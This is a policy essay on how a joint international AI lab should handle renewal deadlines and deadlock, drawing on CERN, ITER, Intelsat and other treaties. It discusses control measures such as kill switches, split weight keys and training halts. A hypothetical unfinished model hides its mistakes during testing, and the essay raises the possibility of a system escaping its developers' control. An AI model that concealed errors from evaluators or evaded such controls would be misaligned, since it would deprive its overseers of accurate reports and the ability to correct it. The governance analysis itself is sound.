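| What silence means | The agreement continues until 2036 and then ends | Without a complaint, relief continues and becomes permanent in October 2025; after a complaint, it ends in thirty days |
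| Who must act | The three heads of government, to extend | One participant, to complain; then the Council, to keep the relief |
| How many must agree | All three | Nine of fifteen members, with no permanent member against |
| How long the next term lasts | 16 years | Until the next complaint, or October 2025 at the latest |
| Whether renewal can be repeated | Yes, without limit | Yes, after each complaint until October 2025 |

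The USMCA's rule keeps the existing trade rules in force during a deadlock, but only for ten years. Resolution 2231 protected the power to restore sanctions by making sanctions relief end if a complaint led to a deadlock. Drafters therefore have to decide whether it would be worse for an arrangement to continue by accident or to end by accident. A joint AI lab might need different rules for different parts of its work. Its members might want the lab to survive a disagreement, but a dangerous project to stop unless enough of them agreed to continue it.

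Ten years of continued trade favor the countries that are content with the present terms, which in 2026 were Canada and Mexico. The need for unanimity favors the United States, which can best tolerate uncertainty because its economy depends much less on its neighbors than theirs do on it. Canada and Mexico still did better than they would have under the original American proposal of a five-year term with a presidential decision at the end, under which they could have lost the agreement in 2025.

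Resolution 2231 favored the complaining side much more strongly. Britain, France and the United States could each veto the continuation of relief, so a valid complaint from any of the three was almost certain to succeed if that country insisted. Germany could complain but had no veto, and a complaint by Iran would only have brought sanctions back on itself. When the United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions, the procedure gave Iran no useful remedy. The deal did record Iran's position that it could stop keeping its commitments if sanctions returned, and from 2019 Iran gradually did so.

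Iran's one advantage was that the procedure had an end date. In August 2025 its opponents had only two months left to use it, and this deadline probably made them more willing to do so than if the power had lasted indefinitely.

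## How joint research organizations continue or end

A joint AI lab would employ scientists and own machines, unlike the USMCA and Resolution 2231, which set rules for governments. Several proposals model the lab on CERN, Europe's particle physics laboratory, or Intelsat, a satellite network that governments founded in 1964. The table compares these two with ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, and the International Space Station.

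| Organization | Fixed term | If the members decide nothing | Vote needed to continue | If one member leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CERN | None | It continues | None | It continues, unless fewer than five members remain |
| ITER | 35 years, to October 2042 | It ends | All members, at least six years before the end | It continues, and the member still owes its share of construction |
| International Space Station | None | The treaty continues, but the partners' commitments to operate the station run out | None for the treaty; each partner decides how long it will operate | The treaty continues, and the partners try to agree on exit terms |
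| Intelsat, 1964 to 1973 | None; interim rules until permanent ones replaced them | It continues | None | It continues |

### CERN has no renewal rule

CERN's founding treaty, the *Convention for the Establishment of a European Organization for Nuclear Research* (1953), has no end date. The member states can agree to dissolve the organization at any time. Otherwise it dissolves only if "there are less than five Member States". CERN began with twelve members and now has more than twenty.

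No member could leave CERN during the first seven years. Since then, members have been able to withdraw by written notice, which takes effect "at the end of the financial year following that in which notice is given". CERN's financial year is the calendar year, so notice given in 2027 would take effect on December 31, 2028. This gives the laboratory between one and two years to adjust its budget.

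CERN continued after Yugoslavia left in 1961 and Spain in 1969. Spain rejoined in 1983. Rejoining can be difficult because CERN's convention generally requires every member to agree to an admission. A new member also pays a special contribution toward equipment that the others have already bought. A state therefore gains less by waiting to join until the others have built a working accelerator.

The convention also limits the harm a member can do by staying. A member normally loses its vote if its debts exceed its contributions for the current and previous years. Two-thirds of all members can expel a state that fails to meet its obligations.

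CERN has no renewal deadline, but its Council must adopt a budget every year by a two-thirds majority of the members present and voting, with one vote per member. Neither the convention nor its financial protocol specifies what happens if the Council adopts no budget, although the Council can cover this in separate financial rules. The founders of a joint AI lab would do better to specify this in the treaty, because even a lab with a permanent legal basis cannot work without money.

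### ITER must decide six years early

ITER's members are China, India, Japan, Russia, South Korea, the United States and Euratom, which hosts the reactor. Their agreement entered into force on October 24, 2007. Article 24 (Official Journal of the European Union, 2006) gives the agreement "an initial duration of 35 years". The last five years are set aside for deactivating the reactor, unless the host accepts a shorter period. ITER's Council, on which every member sits, can extend the term, but it must decide "by unanimity at least six years before the expiry".

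| Latest date | Step |
|---|---|
| October 2034 | The Council sets up a committee to advise on an extension |
| October 2035 | The committee reports on the state of the reactor, the reasons for extending and the cost |
| October 2036 | The Council extends the agreement unanimously, or confirms its end and plans the shutdown |
| October 2037 | The five years of deactivation begin, if there is no extension |
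| October 2042 | The agreement ends, if there is no extension |
| October 2052 | The agreement ends after the longest possible extension |

The Council can extend the agreement by no more than ten years in total, and only if the extension would not change the nature of ITER's activities or the way the members share the cost. To make either change, the members would have to amend the agreement, and every member would have to ratify the amendment.

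Delays have made this option almost necessary. Under a schedule ITER's management presented in 2024, experiments begin in 2034, and the reactor first runs on deuterium and tritium, the fuel it was designed to test, in 2039. Under the original term, the members would have to start shutting it down in 2037. A full extension would allow about eight years of work with the fuel, if deactivation also started ten years later.

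The Council must therefore decide by October 2036, before the most important experiments have begun. A single refusal would prevent an extension. With the invented odds from the five-member example, all seven members would vote in favor only 32 percent of the time. The real odds are surely better, because a member that refused would waste what it had spent on the reactor, though it might still hold out for a better deal.

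The early deadline is useful because a large reactor takes years to shut down safely and the members need to know who will pay. But unlike the USMCA's review clause, Article 24 doesn't let ITER's Council extend the agreement after the deadline, so members who decided late to continue would probably need to amend it.

### What a member owes after leaving ITER

Any member except the host has been able to withdraw since October 2017. As at CERN, withdrawal takes effect at the end of the following financial year. The departing member still owes its contribution to construction costs and, if it leaves while the reactor is operating, its share of decommissioning costs.

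This rule partly solves Harstad's hold-up problem. Members can invest in parts that are useless outside the project with less fear that a partner will quit and leave them to pay for the rest. The rule also weakens the threat to leave, because a member that left would save only its later running costs.

Collecting the money could be harder. Under ITER's agreement, disputes go to consultation and mediation, and to arbitration only if the parties concerned agree. CERN's convention is stricter. If the Council cannot settle a dispute between members, it goes to the International Court of Justice unless those members choose another method.

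An earlier stage of ITER shows why such a rule was attractive. Euratom, Japan, Russia and the United States designed the reactor under an agreement signed in 1992. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision* (1998) approved an extension on Euratom's behalf in June 1998, about a month before the agreement was due to end. The United States left the following year. The other three finished a smaller and cheaper design, and the United States returned in 2003. Extending an agreement keeps the legal framework in place but does not guarantee that every member will keep paying.

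### The space station's treaty and its operating dates

Canada, Japan, Russia, the United States and eleven European countries signed the intergovernmental agreement for the International Space Station in January 1998. According to Verdragenbank, a Dutch treaty database, it took effect between Russia and the United States in March 2001. By then astronauts had been living on the station for almost five months, because the partners had agreed to apply the treaty provisionally.

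The treaty has no end date. Article 28 lets a partner state withdraw "at any time" on at least one year's notice (reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, 1998). Once a partner gives notice, the others "shall endeavor to reach agreement" with it on exit terms before it leaves, so that the program can continue. The article has no provision for what happens if they fail to agree.

Canada has stricter duties because the treaty calls its contribution "an essential part of the Space Station". If Canada withdraws, it must enable the United States to keep using the Canadian equipment and quickly hand over any drawings, software, tools and spare parts the United States requests. The two countries would negotiate a withdrawal agreement, with compensation to Canada for any equipment it transferred.

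Article 28 places no such duty on Russia, although the station relies heavily on Russian engines to hold its orbit. The founders of a joint AI lab could copy the Canadian clause for any member that supplies something the lab cannot replace. They would have to add it at the start, because a member gains bargaining power once the others depend on it.

The treaty also does not commit the partners to operate the station until any particular year; they make those commitments separately. Current US law allows NASA to operate it until 2030, and a bill described in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Commerce Committee Passes Landmark NASA Authorization Act* would extend this to September 30, 2032. AIAA's *U.S. Lawmakers Move to Keep ISS Operational Through 2032* (2026) explains that Congress wants to give companies more time to build replacements.

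Russia has also moved its end date for operating the station. In August 2025 Dmitry Bakanov, the head of Russia's space agency, said that he and American officials had agreed to operate it until 2028. In July 2026 he announced joint operation through 2030, according to The Moscow Times' *Russia and U.S. Agree to Extend ISS Operations Through 2030* (2026). Zvezda's *Россия и США договорились продолжить совместную работу на МКС до 2030 года* (2026) reported that nobody signed any documents.

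On September 11, Bakanov told the broadcaster Vesti that there was still no final agreement. In late October he said that the Americans had asked to operate the station until 2030, and that it would be removed from orbit in 2031 or 2032. RIA Novosti reported that a Russian deputy prime minister said on the same day that the partners were discussing operation until 2032.

This looseness has helped the station survive. In July 2022, months after the full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Bakanov's predecessor said that Russia would leave after 2024. Russia never gave the formal notice that Article 28 requires, so it could stay without rejoining or asking any parliament to approve a new treaty. If the treaty had expired in 2024, the partners would have had to negotiate an extension during the war.

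But a treaty without an end date is little help to a company or agency planning experiments for 2031. The station's operating dates matter more, and officials can revise those in an interview. If Russia stopped operating its part of the station in 2028, it could still be a party to the treaty, but its partners would have to find another way to keep the station in orbit. The equipment also wears out regardless of what the partners decide, and air leaks on the aging station have recently strained relations between the U.S. and Russian space agencies.

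### Intelsat's interim rules lasted longer than planned

The governments that founded Intelsat in 1964 did not know how satellite communications would develop or how many countries would use them, so they signed an interim agreement and planned to write permanent rules once they had some experience. A committee was to report on those rules by January 1, 1969, and the governments hoped to bring them into force a year later. The interim agreement would stay in force until the permanent one replaced it.

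The interim rules favored the United States. Votes depended on how much each member had invested, and the American member, a private company called Comsat, began with 61 percent. Comsat also managed the system. The other members could decide nothing without Comsat, though it needed some of their support on important decisions.

Formal talks opened in Washington in February 1969, and the governments adopted a text in May 1971. It then needed approval from two-thirds of the member governments, together representing at least two-thirds of the investment shares. Comsat's share was large enough for the United States to block the agreement alone, and the other governments could block it if more than a third of the members withheld approval. The agreement entered into force on February 12, 1973, three years late.

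The new Intelsat agreement had to enter into force within eighteen months of opening for signature, and it did so with eight days to spare. If it had missed the deadline, the agreement would have failed, but Intelsat would have continued under the interim agreement. The governments could therefore set a strict deadline without risking the network.

Intelsat kept working throughout the talks. Its satellites covered the whole world by 1969, and more than seventy governments had joined by the time the members adopted the permanent agreement. If the interim agreement had expired at the start of 1970, the members would have had to extend it during the talks, and each could have demanded something in return.

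The default also favored the United States, because Comsat kept its votes and its management role as long as the talks went on. Other members could leave, but they would have lost access to the only global network. This probably helps explain the delay.

Still, the United States gave up a great deal. The permanent agreement capped any one member's representative at 40 percent of the votes on the new board and set Comsat's management role to end after six years. The interim agreement had provided for new arrangements from the beginning, so the United States could not easily present its control as permanent. European governments could also develop their own regional satellites, and the organization needed customers around the world, so it had to keep other countries interested.

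Intelsat is encouraging evidence for a default that preserves existing terms while members renegotiate. But its members broadly wanted the same service and disagreed mainly about who would run it and who would get the contracts. Dziuda and Loeper's warning about lasting defaults would matter more for a joint AI lab if only some members came to think its work was too dangerous.

### The Generation IV framework and a late signature

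The United States launched the Generation IV International Forum in 2001. Twelve parties, including the United States, China, Russia and Euratom, joined its framework agreement to share research on new types of nuclear reactor. The agreement entered into force on February 28, 2005 for ten years, and extending it required a positive decision.

The parties opened a ten-year extension for signature on February 26, 2015, two days before the deadline. Euratom did not sign until November 16, 2016, according to the European Commission's *Recommendation for a Council Decision* (2025). It could keep working on the joint projects because the extension let parties that had missed the deadline collaborate "on a transitional basis".

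That clause took little effort to write and prevented a long interruption. It would be just as useful to a joint AI lab if all the members had agreed to continue but their parliaments worked at different speeds, though it would not help if the members themselves had not agreed.

By early 2023 some members thought that Russia's war against Ukraine made fruitful work with Russia impossible. The extended agreement was due to expire on February 28, 2025. They negotiated a new agreement, to begin the next day, instead of extending the old one again. The new agreement had nearly the same scientific aims and was open to every existing party except Russia.

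The expiry date thus let the members drop one partner without expelling it. The forum's documents without end dates were harder to deal with. Its founding charter originally had a ten-year term, but the signatories removed the end date in 2011. The Commission explains that if the willing members had simply withdrawn from the old arrangements, others might have stayed in the charter and set up a rival forum. The drafters avoided this by giving the new agreement its own governing bodies. Two smaller memoranda also had no end date, so each participant had to withdraw from them separately.

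To start again under a new agreement, the participants had to replace the arrangements for every research system and project, and each party had to join under its own procedures. The drafters allowed three years for this and let listed parties continue their projects in the meantime.

Euratom needed that time again, because the Commission did not recommend joining the new agreement until July 2025, four months after the old one expired. Until it joined, Euratom could take part in projects but could not sign the broader arrangements that govern research on each reactor type.

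This precedent might worry a member of a joint AI lab. If the lab's agreement expires every ten years, a majority can exclude a partner by founding a new lab without it the day after the agreement expires. CERN's rule gives a member more protection, because the others can expel it only for failing to meet its obligations. Whether that protection is desirable depends on why the others want the member to leave.

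### Two short extensions and a lapse

The science and technology agreement between the United States and China dates from January 1979. It lets the two countries' government agencies cooperate on research, and the governments usually renewed it for five years at a time. The 2018 renewal was due to expire on August 27, 2023.

By then some members of Congress wanted to let the agreement expire because they feared that China would use joint research for military purposes. Many American scientists wanted to keep it, arguing that the United States also learned from Chinese research. The Biden administration twice extended it for six months to negotiate changes. It lapsed on August 27, 2024.

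On December 13, 2024, the governments signed a protocol that amended the agreement and extended it for five years from the date it lapsed. The new version covers basic research between government agencies. It excludes critical and emerging technologies such as artificial intelligence and has stronger terms on researcher safety and data sharing.

The three-and-a-half-month gap probably did limited damage, because universities and companies could cooperate without the agreement, which does not itself pay for research. The sixteen months of uncertainty before the new text may have mattered more, since an agency planning a three-year project could count on only six months of legal coverage.

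However, the United States used the expiry date to obtain a narrower agreement that it could defend at home, as it had used the expiry of its nuclear agreement with China to seek a new one.

### Keeping the organization while limiting its work

The science agreement survived because the two governments agreed to do less under it. CERN's convention builds in a similar choice by separating membership from participation in each research program.

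CERN's existing programs continue without a new vote, but a major new one needs approval from two-thirds of all members. Each member chooses which programs to join and pays only for those, though it must join at least one in CERN's basic program. If the vote on a new accelerator fails, nobody builds it, but the laboratory and its existing research continue by default.

A decision that directly concerns one program also needs the votes of two-thirds of its participants. Suppose CERN had 24 members and nine of them ran a program together. Changing the program's definition would take at least sixteen members' votes, including six of the nine participants'. Neither the nine nor the other fifteen could expand or rewrite the program without votes from the other group.

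This structure let CERN expand. In the 1960s, it wanted to build a much more powerful accelerator at a second site. The Belgian Chamber of Representatives recorded that CERN amended its convention instead of creating another organization, so that one council and one finance committee could oversee both laboratories. Every member had to accept the amendment in writing, which took from December 1967 to January 1971, and the original laboratory kept operating during that time.

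CERN can also end outside partnerships without disturbing its own work. Its cooperation agreement with Russia, which was never a member, renewed automatically every five years unless one side gave six months' notice. After Russia invaded Ukraine, CERN's Council decided not to let the agreement renew, and it ended in November 2024.

ITER is less distinct from its work because it exists to build and run one machine. A vote against extending the agreement is therefore also a vote to shut the reactor down. The same would be true of an AI lab founded to train a single model. A lab with several projects could survive the end of any one of them, unless its agreement made them all depend on the same vote.

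CERN's rules would still need changes before they could govern dangerous research. The Council does not have to renew its approval for a program to continue, and members outside the program usually cannot vote on how it is run. That is reasonable for an accelerator, whose costs fall mainly on the states that chose to build it. But an advanced AI system could harm members that had refused to take part, and they would usually have no vote on its operation after the first approval.

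## Which renewal rule suits a joint AI lab in deadlock

Most people who have drafted plans for a joint AI lab want closer control over its research than CERN's rules provide, but few have specified what should happen if the members cannot agree by a deadline.

### What the proposals provide

The fullest text is a draft treaty in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), by the research organization Forethought. AGI (artificial general intelligence) here means a system that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can. Forethought takes Intelsat as its model. Its earlier paper, *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), argues that a satellite network is a closer parallel than a physics laboratory or the wartime atomic bomb project, because AGI would probably serve mainly commercial purposes.

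The treaty would create an organization led by the United States, with nine founding members. Like the 1964 Intelsat agreement, the treaty is only interim. The members must make definitive arrangements within five years of developing AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. The draft has no rule for what happens if they miss that deadline, and no clause on withdrawal.

Votes would be allocated according to investment. The United States would hold 52 percent of the equity and the other eight founders 15 percent between them, with the rest set aside for later investors and other countries in good standing. The United States could therefore decide alone anything that needs a simple majority. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes, including when to deploy a model and when to release its weights, the numbers produced by training that are needed to run it. Starting a new training run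 is not on the list of major decisions, although a general policy on scaling up would need two-thirds approval.

The two-thirds rule may also protect the smaller founders less than it appears to. If nobody had yet bought the remaining equity and only the founders' shares counted, the United States would have 52 votes out of 67, or 78 percent. Forethought's summary of the plan avoids this problem by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founders, or six of the nine, but the treaty text omits that condition.

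*Building CERN for AI* (Petropoulos, Pataki and colleagues, 2025), written for the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes a European-led lab. National representatives would sit on its board, with votes partly weighted by investment and a weighted supermajority required for major decisions. The European Commission might hold a tie-breaking seat. The board could suspend a member's votes and, in extreme cases, expel it. The chapters on governance, membership, funding and legal form give the lab no term, renewal rule or exit clause, though they include a call for long-term funding and mention that CERN's first members had to stay for seven years.

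Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis (2023), in *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)*, propose allowing advanced AI development in a single international lab and banning large training runs everywhere else. The lab would begin with models about as capable as existing ones, prove them safe, and only then expand slowly. If it could not prove safety, it would stop building and wait for new evidence. The proposal does not cover voting, duration, exit or renewal. Miotti has since called for a prohibition in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* (2026).

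A joint lab might also operate under an international limit on AI development, and two recent drafts of such a limit include rules on duration. One is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on risks from advanced AI. The agreement would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. It has no end date. An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, can amend it by consensus, and a review conference meets every three years.

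A party can leave the MIRI agreement on twelve months' notice if extraordinary events threaten its supreme interests, but it must first give up or disable its large clusters of AI chips. One possible condition for lifting the agreement's limits is a globally monitored development project, which could be a joint lab. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) presented the agreement again. The related *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes its articles as illustrative and says its writers are not policymakers.

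Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, prefers a fixed term of five years for the limits, during which a new organization would propose conditions for easing them. If the parties could not agree on those conditions, they could agree to extend the limits by two years or end them. A party could leave on four months' notice if extraordinary events occurred.

| Proposal | Duration | Voting | Leaving | If the members deadlock at the deadline |
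|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forethought, joint lab | Interim, until five years after AGI or 2045 | By equity; two-thirds for major decisions | No clause | No rule |
| Petropoulos and colleagues, joint lab | No term | Partly by investment; supermajority for major decisions | Expulsion, but no exit clause | No deadline, so no rule |
| Hausenloy and colleagues, joint lab and ban | Silent | Silent | Silent | Silent |
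| Scher and colleagues, limit | Unlimited | Consensus of the Executive Council to amend | Twelve months' notice, without AI chips | The limits stay |
| Finke, limit | Five years, then two more by agreement | Agreement of all parties, or of a chosen group | Four months' notice | The limits apparently end |

The same renewal rule has opposite effects on a limit on AI training and on a joint lab, because expiry frees developers from the limit but ends the lab's authority to train. MAGIC, for example, would both found a lab and ban training elsewhere. If the whole treaty expired in a deadlock, the careful shared project would have to stop and national projects could start.

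### Why a missed vote should not close the lab

The best argument for automatic renewal is that letting the treaty expire would start a race, even if some members voted against extending it because they wanted slower development. If the members disagree over safety and fail to extend the treaty, each government is free to begin its own program the next morning, probably with researchers and chips that the lab has just released.

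A lapse would also leave nobody clearly responsible for the lab's secrets. Hausenloy and colleagues want scientists to work in separate compartments, pass strict background checks and sign non-disclosure and non-compete agreements. If the lab ceased to exist, it could not enforce those agreements. A commodity council that winds up can sell its stocks and divide the proceeds, but no later settlement can recover model weights that someone copied while the lab was closing.

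An expiry date can cause damage before it arrives. Finke points out that developers who expect a limit to expire can use the remaining time to prepare a burst of new work, and lobbyists can organize around the date. If a joint lab's members expected it to close, they would have similar reasons to keep their best researchers at home and reserve chips for themselves.

Automatic renewal avoids all this and places a modest burden on a reluctant member. The member pays its share for another term, but it keeps its seat, its inspectors and its access to information about what the lab is doing. If it still wants to leave, it can give notice.

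### Why silence should not approve a stronger model

Supporters of reauthorization can accept this and still object to how the lab would use its extra term. A government that agreed to fund models like those already on the market has not agreed to fund systems that could replace most of its country's workers or help design weapons. If the treaty renews automatically, the government's earlier consent also covers these new systems.

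Deadlock makes the objection stronger. Members are most likely to disagree when test results worry some of them and excite others. Automatic renewal then gives the optimists what they want without having to persuade anyone. Scher and colleagues argue that nobody can reliably predict when a system will acquire dangerous capabilities, so governments need to stop before they train it. Once it is trained, they also have to control every use of it.

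For an organization, an unwanted renewal is usually easier to correct than a lapse, but for permission to train a model, the lapse may be easier to correct. A lab that misses a vote can start its training run a month later. Once the model is finished, a member that objects to it can't make the others forget how they built it, or recall the weights if they have leaked.

As a rough illustration, suppose members miss ten votes and would have voted yes in nine of them if they had had another month. If the default is to stop, the result is nine needless stops. If the default is to continue, the result is one unwanted continuation. Let p be the chance that a missed vote would have passed, L the harm from a needless stop and U the harm from an unwanted continuation. Continuing is the better default when pL is greater than (1 − p)U. If p is 90 percent, continuing is better when U is less than nine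 times L.

For the organization, U is another term's dues and L is the loss of a trained staff and a secure site, so continuing is clearly the better default. For a stronger model, L is a few weeks or months of delay and U could be a system that escapes its developers' control. Even governments that think an escape unlikely may put its expected harm at well over nine times the harm of the delay. The figures are invented, but the comparison suggests that a lab needs different defaults for its existence and for its next model.

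### How quickly a permission goes out of date

Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of three each year, as researchers find better methods. After two years, a fixed amount of computation can therefore do what once took nine times as much. The multiple rises to 27 after three years and 243 after five. Suppose the members vote to allow training runs of up to 10²⁶ operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. Five years later, a run at that limit could produce a model that would have taken about 2.4 × 10²⁸ operations at the time of the vote.

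On these figures, a five-year permission sets almost no limit. A two-year permission is easier to defend, but only if progress stays near its average, and it sometimes jumps. According to the same research, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced about two years' worth of average progress by itself. Forethought describes a more extreme possibility that governments might come to take seriously, in which methods improve 100,000-fold within a year, a gain that would take more than ten years at the average rate.

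Scher and colleagues chose three-year reviews and noted that the interval might need to be shorter. With a shorter interval, though, a lab's members would spend much of their time preparing for the next vote. It would be better for the lab's permission to train to end on a set date or when its models reach a set level of capability, whichever comes first. For example, the members could authorize two years of training but require a new vote as soon as the models could do most of the lab's research.

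The organization needs a much longer term. Petropoulos and colleagues estimate that their lab would cost €30 billion to €35 billion over its first three years, including about €25 billion for data centers, and that AI chips last about four years. A member asked to pay for chips that last four years has good reason to resist an agreement that might close the lab after two. This is Harstad's hold-up problem again, and members can avoid it by setting a short term only for the permission to train stronger models.

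### The day after a failed vote

Suppose five states own a lab and have one vote each. Hospitals and ministries in all five countries use its current model. A stronger model is sixty days into a ninety-day training run. One member, the host, has half of the lab's chips on its territory. As in Forethought's plan, the lab encrypts the weights and gives each member a part of them, and two-thirds of the members, which here means four, must agree to decrypt them.

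The lab's two-year authorization to train stronger models runs out at midnight on June 30, 2030. That afternoon, three members vote to renew it. One votes against because recent tests of the unfinished model showed it hiding its mistakes. The fifth cannot vote because its government fell the week before.

The outcome on July 1 depends on which version of the agreement the five members signed. In the first three versions in the table, a single two-year term covers everything, including the lab's existence and the members' promise not to train large models elsewhere. Under the divided rule, only the permission to train stronger models expires, and renewing it takes four votes.

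| On July 1 | Automatic renewal | Unanimous reauthorization | Majority reauthorization | Divided rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | Continues | Loses its authorization; the host may try to finish it | Continues | Stops, and the lab saves the unfinished model |
| Weights | Stay under the lab's protection | Need a new guardian | Stay under the lab's protection | Stay under the lab's protection; nobody may train them further |
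| Deployed model | Keeps running | Shuts down, or runs without shared inspection | Keeps running | Keeps running without upgrades |
| Staff | Stay | Lose their employer | Stay | Stay; the training team studies the unfinished model |

Under automatic renewal, the vote changes nothing. Suppose the deadline for notice was December 31, six months before the term ended, and the tests that alarmed the dissenting member took place the following spring. The member now has to wait until the end of 2031 to give notice, and the lab will have finished this model and perhaps several more by then.

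Forethought proposes giving the leaders of every founding member access to kill switches in the data centers. If one member could use a switch alone, a dissenter might immediately stop a run that the treaty allowed to continue, and the others would call this sabotage. Founders who choose automatic renewal therefore have to decide whether the switches are only for emergencies and who can declare one.

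Under unanimous reauthorization, the run loses its legal authority, as the dissenter wanted, but so do the inspectors who could confirm that it has stopped. The three members in favor cannot decrypt the stored weights without a fourth. But to serve the hospitals, the lab has to keep a usable copy of the current model on its machines, half of which are in the host country. The host could keep the model running, call this a humanitarian measure, and hire the engineers who know how to improve it. The founders could reduce this danger with a winding-up clause like the cocoa agreement's, which would keep a small staff in charge of the weights. But that staff would have to guard the organization's most valuable assets just after its members had failed to agree.

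Under majority reauthorization, three votes are enough to continue everything for two years, including the dissenter's duty to pay for a model it considers dangerous. The result is also fragile, because if one of the three had been unable to vote, the lab would have closed, just as it would under the unanimity rule. If votes followed Forethought's equity shares, the largest member could pass a simple majority vote alone, regardless of the other four members' concerns.

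Under the divided rule, the engineers save a copy of the unfinished model and stop training. The hospitals are unaffected. The inspectors and the ban on outside training stay in place, and the researchers spend July finding out why the model hid its mistakes. In August the fifth member forms a government. If it votes yes, the run has four votes and resumes on day 61. If it votes no, the lab has lost some time on one project.

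### How the divided rule would work

The divided rule suits this lab best because the members disagreed only about the next model. None of them wanted to close the lab, expose the weights or cut off the hospitals. The table gives one possible version of this rule for five members.

| Part of the arrangement | If the members make no decision | Votes needed to change this |
|---|---|---|
| The organization, its staff and its basic budget | Continue | Four, to close the lab |
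| Protection of the weights, and inspections | Continue | Five, to end them |
| The ban on large training runs outside the lab | Continues | Five, to end it |
| Models already in use | Keep running without upgrades | Three, to switch one off |
| Training or deploying a stronger model | Stops | Four, to approve it |

Switching a model off takes fewer votes than approving a stronger one, since a mistaken shutdown is usually easier to reverse. That might not be true for hospitals that depend on the model, so the founders could require a short transition period except in emergencies.

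The basic budget also has to continue by default. Otherwise, members that wanted to train a stronger model could refuse to pay for security until the others agreed to it. Last year's budget minus the money for new training runs would be a simple starting point.

Several proposals already contain parts of this rule. MAGIC would stop building when it could not prove safety, but its ban on outside training would stay in place. Under the MIRI agreement, the limits would remain until the Executive Council agreed to change them. Petropoulos and colleagues suggest fixing in advance which extra checks apply once AI reaches certain levels, so that the members do not have to invent them under pressure.

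Inspectors could also enforce part of the division physically. Scher and colleagues explain that, with the methods of 2025, chips need much faster connections to train a model than to run one. If the vote on a stronger model failed, inspectors could replace the fast cables with slow ones and leave the hospitals' service running. Scher and colleagues also suggest a lock on each chip that several countries must keep renewing. That would be reauthorization in hardware, and it would make sense for a joint lab only on its training chips.

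The earlier example used invented odds, with each member supporting a proposal 85 percent of the time. At those odds, at least four of the five members would approve a stronger model in 84 percent of votes. The other 16 percent of votes would delay a model without endangering the lab.

### Defining a stronger model

The divided rule depends on a boundary that engineers find hard to draw. The easiest measure is the number of operations in a training run, because inspectors can estimate it from the chips used and the time taken. But the proposed limits differ widely. Scher and colleagues would ban runs above 10²⁴ operations, fewer than some well-known 2025 models used. Forethought's treaty would require members to get approval only above 10²⁷, a thousand times higher.

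Any fixed limit also becomes less effective as methods improve. Hausenloy and colleagues propose lowering the limit over time. At the average rate of progress, a limit of 10²⁶ would have to fall to about 3.3 × 10²⁵ after one year and 1.1 × 10²⁵ after two. A sudden advance like the transformer would still outpace these reductions.

A lab could also stay under the limit by dividing its work. Ten successive increases of 30 percent, each too small to need a vote, would compound to a nearly fourteenfold increase. The agreement should therefore compare each model with the last one the members approved. It should also count all the training a model receives, including the later stages that now account for much of the improvement, as Petropoulos and colleagues note.

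Tests of what a model can do come closer to what worries governments, but the lab can run them only once the model exists, and Hausenloy and colleagues warn that systems may improve rapidly during training. A case Finke describes should also make governments cautious about good results. Well-rewarded testers spent a total of 3,000 hours trying to make a protected system produce harmful output, and none succeeded on all ten test cases. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people did so within five days.

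The best available option is probably to use both measures. Members would approve a maximum amount of computation before each run, and inspectors would test the model at fixed points during it. If the model crossed an agreed capability level, the run would stop until the members voted, even if most of the approved computation remained unused.

Someone also has to decide doubtful cases, and the lab's own managers have an interest in calling a new model a minor update. In the MIRI agreement, a technical body adjusts the definitions and the Executive Council can veto its changes. A joint lab could similarly let the inspectors' classification stand unless four of the five members overruled it.

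A model already in use raises a harder problem, because if it is good enough at AI research, the lab could make progress toward a stronger system just by running it. Scher and colleagues did not think the models of August 2025 were clearly capable of this, but they expected model use to become harder to monitor as abilities grew. That judgment is more than a year old, and drafters should not rely on it. They could ban using approved models for research on stronger ones during a deadlock, but inspectors would need to see what the models were doing, and some members might object to that.

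### Members who withhold their votes

A member could also block a stronger model to win something unrelated, as Slovakia reportedly did with the EU's sanctions list. The divided rule limits this leverage because the member can delay the next model but can't close the lab or switch off the hospitals' service. With a threshold of four votes, it would also need another member to join it.

The threat to withhold a vote would still carry some leverage, because idle chips lose value. If the lab spent €25 billion on data centers that lasted four years, they would lose about €17 million in value each day, or about €1.5 billion over a ninety-day delay. These figures are upper limits, since buildings outlast chips and the lab could still use the machines to test models or serve customers. Petropoulos and colleagues would let the lab they propose rent out spare computing power, which would reduce both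 the loss from a delay and the leverage from withholding a vote.

Petropoulos and colleagues also list "deliberate obstruction" of the lab's mission among the grounds for expulsion. This might deter a government from using its vote as leverage in talks on fishing or tariffs. It could equally punish a government that honestly thought the next model was dangerous, and the other members would be poor judges of its motives because they want the vote to pass. A milder rule would require any member that votes no to give its reasons in writing and name the evidence that would change its mind. A government could still invent a safety concern, but the lab's researchers could then test it.

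Some members may never want a stronger model, and two of them could hold the lab at its present level for as long as they liked. Scher and colleagues, who expect that a halt might have to last decades, would see this as a reason to support the rule. Members who joined for medical advances or economic growth would disagree, and might leave to found another lab. The ban on outside training is the main obstacle to founding one, so the ban has to bind departing members for some time after they give notice.

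Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because a country outside the agreement could build a large data center in about that time and the parties need to be able to respond. Scher and colleagues want twelve months, so that inspectors can make sure the departing state takes no dangerous capability with it. A lab member less than a year ahead of an outside rival could lose its whole lead while waiting out the longer notice, but the shorter notice would give the remaining members little time to move the weights and chips out of the departing member's reach.

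### Rivals outside the lab

A failed vote stops the lab, but other developers may carry on. Finke assumed in July 2026 that American models were around seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the lab had the same lead and a deadlock stopped it for seven months, a rival working at a steady pace would catch up. Members that wanted to continue would raise this at every vote, and a shorter lead would make their argument more persuasive.

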